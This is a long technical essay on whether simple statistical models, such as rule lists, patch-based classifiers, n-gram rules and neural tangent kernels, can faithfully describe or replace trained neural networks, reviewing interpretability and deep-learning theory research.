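No single simple model could explain all 50 image classifiers, because wherever two copies give different labels, the simple model must differ from at least one of them. If two copies disagree about 16% of photographs, the simple model's average fidelity to the pair cannot exceed 92%. On ObjectNet, the limit is about 75%.

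A simple model that closely matches a network on the inputs used to test it may not match it on others. Suppose a network predicts default when a borrower's debts exceed half their income, and nearly everyone in the bank's records earns about £40,000. A decision tree that only checks whether debts exceed £20,000 could agree with the network 98% of the time on those records. But for an applicant who earns £200,000 and owes £30,000, the network would predict repayment and the tree would predict default.

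Researchers produced this kind of failure on purpose for *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the networks' internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new ones. Sometimes a simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled, and sometimes it did better than the original, which is arguably worse for a safety check because it hides a fault in the original. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how networks change during training, recommends testing explanations on deliberately altered inputs. A correct explanation should predict when the network will fail as well as when it will succeed.

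Even a simple model that matched every output of a network would not show how the network computes them. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this does not follow. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a linear model that uses race could closely reproduce the scores of a model that never received it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, treats the general problem as unsolved. If researchers find no sign of deception in a readable stand-in for a network, they still need evidence that the original works the same way.

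### Rudin's case for using the simple model

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that when the stakes are high, people should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a defendant or patient cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

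Replacing an opaque model with a readable one is realistic because readable models are often just as accurate. On records from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules that a computer found in the data did about as well as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge can check every step, and clerks have fewer entries to get wrong. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

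COMPAS isn't a neural network, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, gave a closer example in his comment on Breiman's essay. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 weights, and Hoadley's readable scorecard slightly outperformed it on the same data. Breiman, who believed that accuracy generally requires complexity, dismissed such results as exceptions. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that they are the norm for data in tables with noisy outcomes, which the inputs do not fully determine.

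She bases this on the Rashomon effect itself. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f whose average error L on the training data is close to that of the best model, f̂:

L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

Here θ is a small tolerance that the researcher chooses. Noise makes it harder to tell good models apart, so more of them fall within this tolerance. A larger set of such models is likelier to contain a simple one, provided that simple models can approximate the complex ones reasonably well. In all 52 datasets the team tried, allowing more complex trees or polynomials reduced the training error at first and then hardly at all. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), a practitioner who only suspects that the data are noisy can expect simple models to do well.

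Readable models can also become more accurate over time because people can correct them. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from messy records dating back to the nineteenth century. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could read the regression and point out errors in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning never even try to build a readable model. For certain high-stakes decisions, she has suggested banning opaque models wherever a readable one performs equally well.

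### What replacement leaves unexplained

Rudin's advice to use a simple model instead is hard to fault for a court or a bank. A bank that switches to a three-line rule knows exactly how it now makes decisions and no longer needs to explain the network. It still doesn't know how the network made its decisions, and Rudin doesn't claim that it does. But a critic who says that the network was "really" just the three-line rule needs evidence of the rule's fidelity to the network, which equal accuracy doesn't establish.

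On noisy tasks, a simple model can match a network's accuracy more easily, but the match reveals less about the network. If both are wrong 30% of the time, they can still disagree on up to 60% of cases. If both are wrong only 2% of the time, they must agree on at least 96% of cases from the same source, so the simple model would predict the network's outputs well, at least on familiar data.

For many tasks, no simple model is as accurate as a neural network. Rudin grants that "unimaginably complex neural network models" dominate image recognition and language. She explains this by saying that these problems are not noisy, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. This works for photographs, but language models first train to predict the next word, and that task is very noisy because most sentences can continue in many ways. Next-word prediction seems instead to fail the other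 condition in her argument, that simple models can approximate the complex ones.

For images, Rudin recommends networks designed to be partly readable. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as those they were built from. The last step, comparing and adding, is easy to follow and is part of what the network really computes. But the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are still an ordinary deep network.

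### Lipton's criticism of the word "interpretable"

So far, "simple" and "readable" have meant nearly the same thing. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) argues that people call linear models interpretable without saying what they mean. They may mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, which he calls simulatability, or that every input and weight makes sense by itself, which he calls decomposability. They may also mean that the fitting procedure is well understood, for instance because it provably leads to a unique solution.

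Linear models clearly do better than deep networks only on the last of these. The hospital regression has too many weights for anyone to work through, unlike the two-neuron lamp network.

Weights also don't always make sense by themselves. Lipton's example is a regression that predicts flu from vaccination. Suppose the vaccine cuts the risk from 30% to 20% for old people and from 10% to 5% for young people, and that 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people are vaccinated. Then 17% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 14% of unvaccinated people. A regression without age as an input would give vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu, but adding age makes the weight negative.

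That example mostly concerns mistakes about the world, since a reader of the regression still knows exactly what it computes. Correlated inputs also make it hard to say what the model itself relies on. Suppose the bank from the first section sends one reminder letter for every missed payment, so that missed payments m and letters r are always equal in its records. These three models then give every borrower the same prediction:

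- η = −2 + 1.5m
- η = −2 + 2.5m − r
- η = −2 + 1.5r

In the second model, letters seem to prevent default, and in the third, missed payments seem not to matter. If the bank starts sending two letters per missed payment, the three models' predictions for a borrower with two missed payments become 73%, 27% and 98% respectively.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in genetics, where linear scores predict a person's traits from genetic variants that often occur together. They built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using different variants from the same groups. The scores did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds.

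Weights can mislead for other reasons too. Breiman fitted a logistic regression with 19 inputs to data on hepatitis patients, and inputs 7 and 11 had the largest standardised weights. A regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone would survive. Input 12 alone gave an error of 15.7%, lower than the 17.4% of the full regression. Inputs 12 and 17 were highly correlated, but removing either from the full regression changed little, so the correlation cannot fully explain why input 12 did not have one of the largest weights.

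Rudin can accept much of this, because she doesn't equate simple with linear. Her preferred models include short rule lists and sums of curves, and she holds that what counts as interpretable depends on the field. Lipton's point about inputs is harder to answer. When a linear model matches a deep network, the linear model's hand-made inputs may be hard to interpret, as they were in his work on medical records.

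The hospital study's time buckets are easier to explain. At the other extreme, a logistic regression could take the values in a network's last hidden layer as its inputs. For a yes-or-no classifier with a sigmoid output, that regression is the network's own last step, so it can match the network perfectly without explaining any of the earlier layers.

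## Simple descriptions of what a trained network computes

No small regression comes close to the accuracy of a good image classifier or language model, but a simple description might still reproduce most of such a network's outputs. For image classifiers, researchers have tried adding up evidence from small patches of a photograph, and for language models, they have tried counting short sequences of words.

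### Adding up patches of a photograph

Before deep learning, the most successful image classifiers counted small local features and ignored where in the picture they were. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, combined this "bag of features" approach with a deep network and named the result BagNet. It classifies a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in four steps:

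1. Divide the photograph into small overlapping patches, for example 33 pixels wide.
2. Run each patch by itself through a deep network, which turns it into 2,048 numbers.
3. Take a weighted sum of those numbers for every category, which gives the patch a score for "flamingo", a score for "typewriter" and so on.
4. Average each category's scores over all the patches, and predict the category with the highest average.

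Moving the patches around doesn't change the result, because an average doesn't depend on order. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence of a bicycle than a real bicycle does. Suppose a patch with a wheel scores 6 for "bicycle", a patch with a frame scores 2 and anything else scores 0. A ten-patch image of a bicycle, with two wheel patches and one frame patch, averages 1.4, while an image with five wheel patches and five empty ones averages 3.

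ImageNet, the standard test, contains photographs in 1,000 categories. With patches 33 pixels wide, each covering 2% of the picture, BagNet ranked the right category among its top five for 87.6% of the test photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. ResNet-50, the network that BagNet modifies, reaches about 93%.

Because the scores add up, anyone can find the patches behind a decision. BagNet identifies the tench, a large fish, mostly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up in photos. It identifies book jackets by their lettering, so it confuses them with T-shirts that have text on them. The adding is simple, but a deep network computes each patch's score, so a person can see that the fingers counted towards "tench" without knowing how the network scored them.

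BagNet could also serve as a description of ordinary networks if they work in roughly the same way. Some evidence suggests they do. BagNet's category scores have a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16, an older deep network, and both networks do poorly on the same categories.

Brendel and Bethge ran a more direct test by covering parts of photographs. When they covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to BagNet, about 13% of the picture, ResNet-50's average confidence in its preferred label fell to 26%. The best of four standard methods for finding important pixels, all with full access to ResNet-50's internals, lowered it only to 38%. BagNet was therefore better at identifying what ResNet-50 relied on, despite having no access to that network.

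They also covered several areas of an image separately and then all at once. In BagNet, the combined effect of covering well-separated areas equals the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for areas more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, so the patch description fits those networks less well.

None of these results measures fidelity, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, but the models' accuracy limits what it can be. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that BagNet's top guess is right for 61% of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's is right for about 76%. The two must therefore disagree on at least about 15% of photographs, and BagNet's fidelity to ResNet-50 could be anywhere from 37% to 85%.

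### Texture, shape and Chapman's shallow patterns

Chapman cites the BagNet study for the view that image classifiers check for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns in parallel. He also cites *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), in which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled that picture "Indian elephant".

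The team showed 1,280 such pictures to people and four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% of ResNet-50's, 17% of VGG-16's and 43% of AlexNet's.

The preference for texture depends on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. Its answers matched the shape rather than the texture 81% of the time. Its top five guesses included the right category for 79% of the repainted photographs. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches, which reaches 70% on ordinary photographs, reached only 10% on the repainted ones after the same training. An ordinary network can therefore learn to do something that a network limited to small patches cannot.

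Later researchers found problems with the experiment. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the added texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape. The textures also contained small shapes. People answered by clicking icons that showed outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticises the score because it is a ratio. A network that gives the shape for 40 pictures in 100 and the texture for 10 has a shape preference of 80%, the same as one that gives the shape for 4 and the texture for 1.

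Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth away texture, keep edges | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Shuffle 9 large tiles | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Shuffle 36 small tiles | 76% | 28% | 62% |

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. But networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

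This changes which patterns the networks use, but it doesn't refute Chapman, since a local outline is also a shallow pattern. A model that uses only a bag of 33-pixel patches would also do badly with 36 shuffled tiles, because the tiles are about 37 pixels wide and about 98% of the patches would straddle a seam. Shuffling nine tiles is a weak test of whether networks use overall shape, because even people recognised the images almost as well with the tiles out of order.

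Doshi and colleagues designed a stricter test. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that contain the same 16 square tiles in different arrangements. For example, one arrangement forms a wolf and the other an elephant. A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly, and guessing among the nine categories would achieve this about 1% of the time. A model that scored each tile separately and added up the scores would reach the same totals for both pictures, so it could never get both right.

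The three BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, and ResNet-50 scored 17%. The best of the 86 networks came close to human performance. Most of these top networks were vision transformers, which process image patches the way a language model processes tokens. One trained to match pictures with captions scored 78%. Another of the same size, trained only to predict categories, scored 24%, though the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet.

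The team then altered DINOv2, one of the better vision transformers, while it was running. Its score collapsed when they let each patch in the middle layers draw information only from patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones. DINOv2 therefore relates distant parts of a picture to each other, which a sum over patches cannot do.

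Larger networks may also rely more on shape. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues reported that their network matched the human balance between shape and texture better than any earlier one. But *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that combine vision with language and found no link between the size of the language model and the preference for shape. Chapman's description fits VGG-16 well and ResNet-50 fairly well, but it leaves out much of what the best recent networks do.

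### Counting word sequences

For language, the simple model to compare is a table of counts. To predict the next token, look up how often each token followed the same few tokens in the training text:

probability of t after a sequence = (times t followed the sequence) / (times the sequence occurred)

A sequence of n tokens is called an n-gram. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well rules like this describe a transformer. Each rule uses up to seven of the most recent tokens, and can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. This gives a few hundred rules. For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities p were closest to the transformer's probabilities q, using the distance

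d = ½ × (sum of |p − q| over all tokens)

which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

Suppose a story has reached "the tired dog", and only three words can follow. With made-up counts, three of the rules might compare with the transformer like this:

| Source of the prediction | slept | barked | ran | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the tired dog" | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.1 |
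| "the (any word) dog" | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.3 |
| "the dog" | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Transformer | 50% | 30% | 20% | |

The rule that keeps all three words is the closest. It also gives the same most likely next word as the transformer, "slept", so this prediction counts as a match.

Nguyen found matches for 78% of predictions by a small transformer trained on simple children's stories, and for 65% by a larger one trained on Wikipedia. Choosing the rule by the largest single difference between p and q, instead of by d, raises these figures to 79% and 68%. In one story, the transformer's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play". The closest rule, which applies after a full stop, any one token and then "loved to", also predicted "play". The story continued with "climb". After "She" in a later sentence beginning "She climbed", the rule predicted "climb" but the transformer predicted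 "would".

These agreement rates rely on hindsight, because Nguyen chose the closest rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. A proper surrogate model needs a way to choose the rule in advance. One standard way is to use the longest run of recent tokens that also occurs in the training text. With runs of up to seven tokens, this method matched the transformer's top prediction only 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia.

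Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, since we can't tell from them which rule will fit next. Enough rules would also guarantee a match. If every token in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, one of them would agree with the transformer every time. To guard against this, Nguyen also reports the average distance for the stories, which fell from 0.74 for rules with one token to 0.27 for rules with up to seven. The longer rules therefore capture something real, but 0.27 is still far from a perfect match.

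Other evidence suggests that transformers aren't simply counting. A transformer can in principle represent any table of n-gram counts. But *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers learned arbitrary next-token probabilities less well than plain counting methods did. A network that worked mainly by counting should have done well on this task, because it requires only counting.

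The rules also fail for a reason unrelated to the amount of training text. If two long prompts end in the same seven tokens but only one begins with "Answer in French", any given rule makes the same prediction for both, while a chatbot that follows the instruction must not. Someone could pick a French rule for one prompt and an English rule for the other, but that choice would depend on the instruction, and the rules don't explain it. The wolf and the elephant pose the same problem for patches, because they differ only as wholes and share the same local pieces.

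### Simple statistics first

Nguyen used the same rules to track how the story model changed during training, comparing it at many points with the closest rule of each length. At first, the model's predictions moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from the rules with four tokens or fewer but kept moving closer to those with six or seven. The model thus learned short-range statistics early and later replaced many of them with longer-range ones.

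Nguyen also trained a larger model on the stories until it began to memorise them, so that its error kept falling on the training stories but rose on new ones. When the model received only the last few tokens of a passage, its error eventually rose even on the training stories, apparently because it was memorising long passages at the expense of what it had learned about short ones. Nguyen suggests using this rise as a signal to stop training, since detecting it requires no separate test data.

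This order of learning makes a simple description more accurate for a half-trained model than for a finished one, at least if the description uses only a few tokens. It is also a reason to be careful with evidence from small or briefly trained models, which may look more like tables of counts than the models people use do.

### A built-in preference for simple functions

Large networks have enough parameters to fit their training examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on new examples. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) investigates why training so often finds one that works.

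They used a task small enough to analyse fully. A lamp with seven switches instead of two has 2⁷ = 128 switch settings, and a rule for the lamp assigns "on" or "off" to each of them. A rule is therefore a string of 128 ones and zeros, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules.

The complexity K of a rule is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints its string. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the team estimated K from how well the string compresses. The string "01" repeated 64 times has a low K, while a string of coin flips almost always has a high one. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a rule picked at random is almost certain to be complex.

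The team picked the network's weights at random instead, 100 million times, and recorded which rule each network followed. The probability of getting a particular rule f was roughly

P(f) ∝ 2^−K(f)

Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of rules but halves the probability of each one, so the two effects cancel. A random network is about as likely to follow some rule with a K of 40 as some rule with a K of 100, although about 2⁶⁰ times as many rules have a K of 100.

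The team trained networks on 64 of the 128 positions and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set perfectly, and one picked at random is wrong on half the test positions on average. The networks did much better than that when the true rule was simple.

To check that the preference for simple rules was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting some networks with much larger random weights. In these networks, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. That was not enough to offset the enormous number of complex rules, and the networks made far more mistakes on simple tasks. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a similar pattern for handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Those tasks are too large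 for the full calculation, so the evidence is less direct.

The preference helps only when the rule to be learned is simple, and all the networks did badly on complex rules. Ard Louis, the senior author, explains in an article for the University of Oxford that networks do no better than guessing when averaged over every possible rule. He adds that the result is too broad to explain why some network designs do better than others on particular data. An earlier version of the paper also suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from tendencies other than a preference for simplicity.

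"Simple" here means that a short program exists, and that program need not be a regression, so these results don't show that networks are simple statistical models. The rule for the seven-switch lamp, "on when an odd number of switches are up", is very short, yet no weighted sum of the switches can follow it, for the same reason as with two switches. The simplest function that fits a large body of text may also be huge, because any program that can reproduce the facts in an encyclopaedia has to store them somehow. Even if a short program exists, the experiments give no method for finding it in a network's weights.

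### What the simple descriptions leave out

For older image classifiers, the patch description is good enough to predict failures. Brendel and Bethge argued that a network that recognises cats by their fur and eyes will fail on cartoon-like pictures that lack them. When Geirhos and colleagues tested a normally trained ResNet-50 on their repainted photographs, its top five guesses included the right category only 16% of the time. People could not have predicted this from its 93% accuracy on ordinary photographs alone.

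High agreement on single tokens is weaker evidence than it seems that simple rules describe a language model. If a rule matches the transformer 78% of the time and the matches are independent, the chance of matching 20 tokens in a row is less than 1%. Many of the matches are also on easy tokens, such as "time" after "once upon a". Tables of counts could predict those decades ago, but they couldn't answer a question or write a working program. A transformer's ability to do these things must lie largely in the predictions that the tables get wrong, or in how it selects among the rules. Nguyen similarly argues that writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request takes more than associations between nearby words.

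The rules also work worst where networks trained on the same data make different predictions. Nguyen trained the story model five times, changing only the order of the training data. A simple rule usually fitted well where the five copies made similar predictions, even if the preceding words were rare in the training text. When the copies differed, no single rule could fit them all, so a researcher has to study a particular copy to predict what it will do.

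A description's average agreement with a model may hardly matter for safety. If the model behaves harmfully in one response out of 10,000, a description that matches 99.9% of its responses could miss every harmful one.

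## Mathematical results that reduce networks to simpler models

A proof can show that a network and a simpler model agree on every input, provided its assumptions hold, whereas testing only measures how often they agree on the inputs tried. Several such proofs exist, and people sometimes cite them as evidence that deep learning is really an old statistical method. How much they imply about real networks depends on their assumptions and on whether the "simpler" model is actually simpler.

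### Very wide networks and the tangent kernel

The best-known reduction starts from the fact that a smooth curve looks like a straight line over a short enough distance. If training moves a network's weights only slightly, a straight-line approximation should describe how the output changes. Let gⱼ(x) be the rate at which the output for input x changes when weight j rises slightly from its starting value, and let Δⱼ be the distance that training moves that weight. With P weights,

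f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Δ₁g₁(x) + Δ₂g₂(x) + … + Δ_P g_P(x)

where f₀ is the output before training. Apart from f₀, this is a linear regression with the g's as inputs and the Δ's as coefficients. The g's can depend on x in complicated ways, but the starting weights determine them completely.

In gradient descent on squared error, a training example xᵢ moves weight j in proportion to the error on that example times gⱼ(xᵢ). This changes the output for a new input x in proportion to the same error times gⱼ(xᵢ)gⱼ(x). Adding up over all the weights gives the total effect of the example, which is proportional to the error times

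K(x, xᵢ) = g₁(x)g₁(xᵢ) + g₂(x)g₂(xᵢ) + … + g_P(x)g_P(xᵢ)

This sum is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights matter in the same way for both inputs, so it measures how similar they are from the network's point of view. If training continues until the errors on all m training examples vanish, the prediction is

f(x) = f₀(x) + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_m K(x, x_m)

where the a's are the numbers that make the formula reproduce every training outcome. This is kernel regression, an example of a kernel method, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

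Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in infinitely wide networks, K no longer depends on the particular random starting weights and stays constant during training. They also gave a formula for it. For one hidden layer of ReLUs without constants, and inputs of equal length, the formula works out, up to scale, to

K = (sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

where θ is the angle between the two inputs in radians. The similarity is 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0.80 at 30°, 0.47 at 60° and 0.16 at 90°.

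Suppose such a network predicts from the wind direction how many degrees the temperature will be above average. It starts with an output of zero everywhere and trains on two days, one with a south wind and +6 degrees and one with a west wind and +2 degrees. These directions are 90° apart, so the weights must satisfy

a₁ + 0.16a₂ = 6 and 0.16a₁ + a₂ = 2

which gives a₁ = 5.83 and a₂ = 1.07. For a wind 30° from south and 60° from west, the trained network predicts 0.80 × 5.83 + 0.47 × 1.07, or about 5.2 degrees. Nobody needs to train the network to find this out.

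The wider a network is, the less each weight has to move to change the output by a given amount, because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, each with a value of about 1, and the network divides the weighted sum of those values by 100, the square root of 10,000. To raise the output by 1, each weight has to move by only 0.01, since 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. With 100 neurons and division by 10, each weight has to move by 0.1. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that for squared error and a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network and its straight-line approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width.

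Lee and colleagues also tested networks of finite width, including an image classifier with 1,024 channels per layer. They trained it on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linear approximation throughout training. They suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may behave this way, though they found that the gap between network and approximation grows with the size of the dataset.

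So a very wide network computes almost exactly the same function as its matching statistical model. That model has a simple form, but it is large. With 50,000 training images, a prediction is a weighted sum of 50,000 similarities, and finding the weights requires a table with 2.5 billion entries.

### When the weights barely move

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training "lazy" when the weights hardly move, and show that this has more to do with the scale of the model's output than with its width. For almost any model whose output starts at zero, multiplying the output by a million means that tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the straight-line approximation holds.

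They used this trick to compare lazy and normal training on CIFAR-10. A widened version of the image classifier VGG-11 labelled 89.7% of test images correctly after normal training but only 61.7% after lazy training. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Both lazy networks did worse than a linear method with random features, which had reached 84.2%.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The lazy networks got only 55% to 61% of their training images right, so they were far from fitting the data. A linearised network that other researchers designed for the purpose reached 77.4% on the test images, though that is still well below 90%. Chizat and colleagues don't deny that sufficiently wide networks are lazy, but they argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. Lee and colleagues deliberately used wide layers and small learning rates, so their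 results show that networks can behave like kernel regressions, but not that most networks in use do.

### Fixed features and learned features

A lazy network lacks feature learning, which *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on the theory of neural networks, describes as neurons becoming selective for patterns in the input that are relevant to the task. In the wind example, directions 30° apart have a similarity of 0.80 whether the network predicts temperature, rainfall or anything else. Training determines only how much each past day counts in the prediction. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise states that a kernel that does not evolve "cannot capture feature learning".

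The sparse parity task shows how much fixed features can limit learning. A lamp has n switches, of which only k are connected. It is on when an odd number of those k are up, and the learner has to work out which ones they are. With 100 switches and five connected, there are about 75 million possible sets. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 30 examples would usually be enough to identify the right one, given unlimited computing time. But *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that a learner relying on noisy averages over the data needs on the order of nᵏ averages, or 10 billion in this case. Gradient descent relies on such averages, so the task is hard for neural networks too.

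Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, studied a version that gives the learner a hint. In half the examples, all the switches are random. In the other half, the connected switches are either all up or all down, so if k is odd, the lamp is on exactly when they are up. Over the whole dataset, each connected switch therefore matches the lamp 75% of the time, while every other switch matches it 50%. Gradient descent can use this difference to build hidden neurons that respond to the connected switches, then learn the odd-or-even rule from those neurons.

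A fixed kernel can use the hint only for the examples where the connected switches agree. For the rest, it needs features suited to that particular set of switches, and a kernel chosen in advance would have to include features for a vast number of possible sets. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) summarises Daniely and Malach's proof, which uses hinge loss, a measure that is 0 for confident correct answers and 1 for a model that always outputs zero. A network of moderate size (growing no faster than some power of n) gets close to 0, whereas every kernel method of moderate size has a loss of at least 1/3.

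The formula in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) gives an idea of the numbers. In a similar task with one switch in 16 connected, a model with N fixed features and weights of overall size at most B has

loss ≥ 1/2 − √N × B / (√2 × 2ᵏ)

With 784 switches, 49 of them connected, a million features and B = 1,000, the lower bound on the loss is about a billionth below 1/2. For the same B, the bound doesn't reach zero until the model has about 1.6 × 10²³ features.

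Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that when only two switches are connected, ordinary training succeeds without the hint, using a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than the number of switches. Training first makes some neurons respond to the relevant switches while the network's weights are still small, then amplifies those neurons.

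For larger k, the network's advantage depends on the hint, a kind of structure in the inputs that *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) calls "crucial". These results also show a disadvantage only for models whose features are chosen before seeing the data. If up is 1 and down is −1, a regression whose only input is the product of the connected switches solves the task perfectly, though the hard part, as with the hospital's time buckets, is knowing which input to build.

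### Theories in which features can change

The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) present the tangent kernel as a first step, then criticize it and introduce a different scaling that allows feature learning. Suppose the network divides the sum over the 10,000 neurons by 10,000 instead of 100. Moving every weight by 0.01 now raises the output by only 0.01. Raising it by 1 requires moving every weight by 1, however wide the layer is, so the hidden neurons can change substantially.

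Theories based on such scalings can follow how each layer's kernel changes throughout training. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) argues that they do so only implicitly, through equations whose unknowns depend on one another, and don't compute the features directly. It gives exact formulas instead, but only for linear networks after one step of gradient descent.

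Other theories measure the kernel after training. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) uses this kernel to calculate a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data constrain the weights. This number can fall during training, which a theory with a fixed kernel cannot explain. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) combines both approaches for networks learning modular addition, the arithmetic used for clock times. It treats the features as nearly fixed early in training and as learned later.

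These results help explain why networks outperform their tangent kernels. But a general theory of how features change doesn't identify the features in a particular language model, so researchers still have to examine that model to find them.

### Domingos's kernel-machine theorem

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) seems to avoid the problem with fixed kernels. Its theorem requires only that the training steps be small enough for the weights to follow a nearly smooth path. The network doesn't have to be very wide, and the kernel doesn't have to stay constant.

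The proof is a kind of bookkeeping. At each moment of training, every example changes the prediction for x by an amount proportional to its error signal times the current tangent kernel. The final output is the starting output plus all these changes. Domingos defines a path kernel as the total of the tangent kernel over the whole of training, and writes the result as

f(x) = b + a₁K_path(x, x₁) + … + a_m K_path(x, x_m)

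where b is the starting output and aᵢ is the average error signal of example i. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples" and doubts that deep learning really discovers new representations of data.

However, aᵢ depends on x, because the average gives more weight to moments when x and xᵢ were more similar. Suppose an example has an error signal of 4 in the first half of training and 1 in the second half. Its similarity to input A is 3 and then 1, and its similarity to input B is 1 and then 3. The path kernel is 4 for both inputs. But the example contributes 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13 to the prediction for A and 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7 to the prediction for B, so aᵢ is 13/4 = 3.25 for A and 7/4 = 1.75 for B.

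In a true kernel machine, as *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) defines it, each aᵢ is a single number, the same for every x. Without that restriction, the formula can represent any function f. With any positive similarity K, setting b to zero and aᵢ to f(x) / (m × K(x, xᵢ)) gives f(x). Domingos concedes in a remark that his weights depend on x, but argues that they play a similar role to ordinary ones. They do come from the training process, so the theorem has some content, but the term "kernel machine" overstates what it shows.

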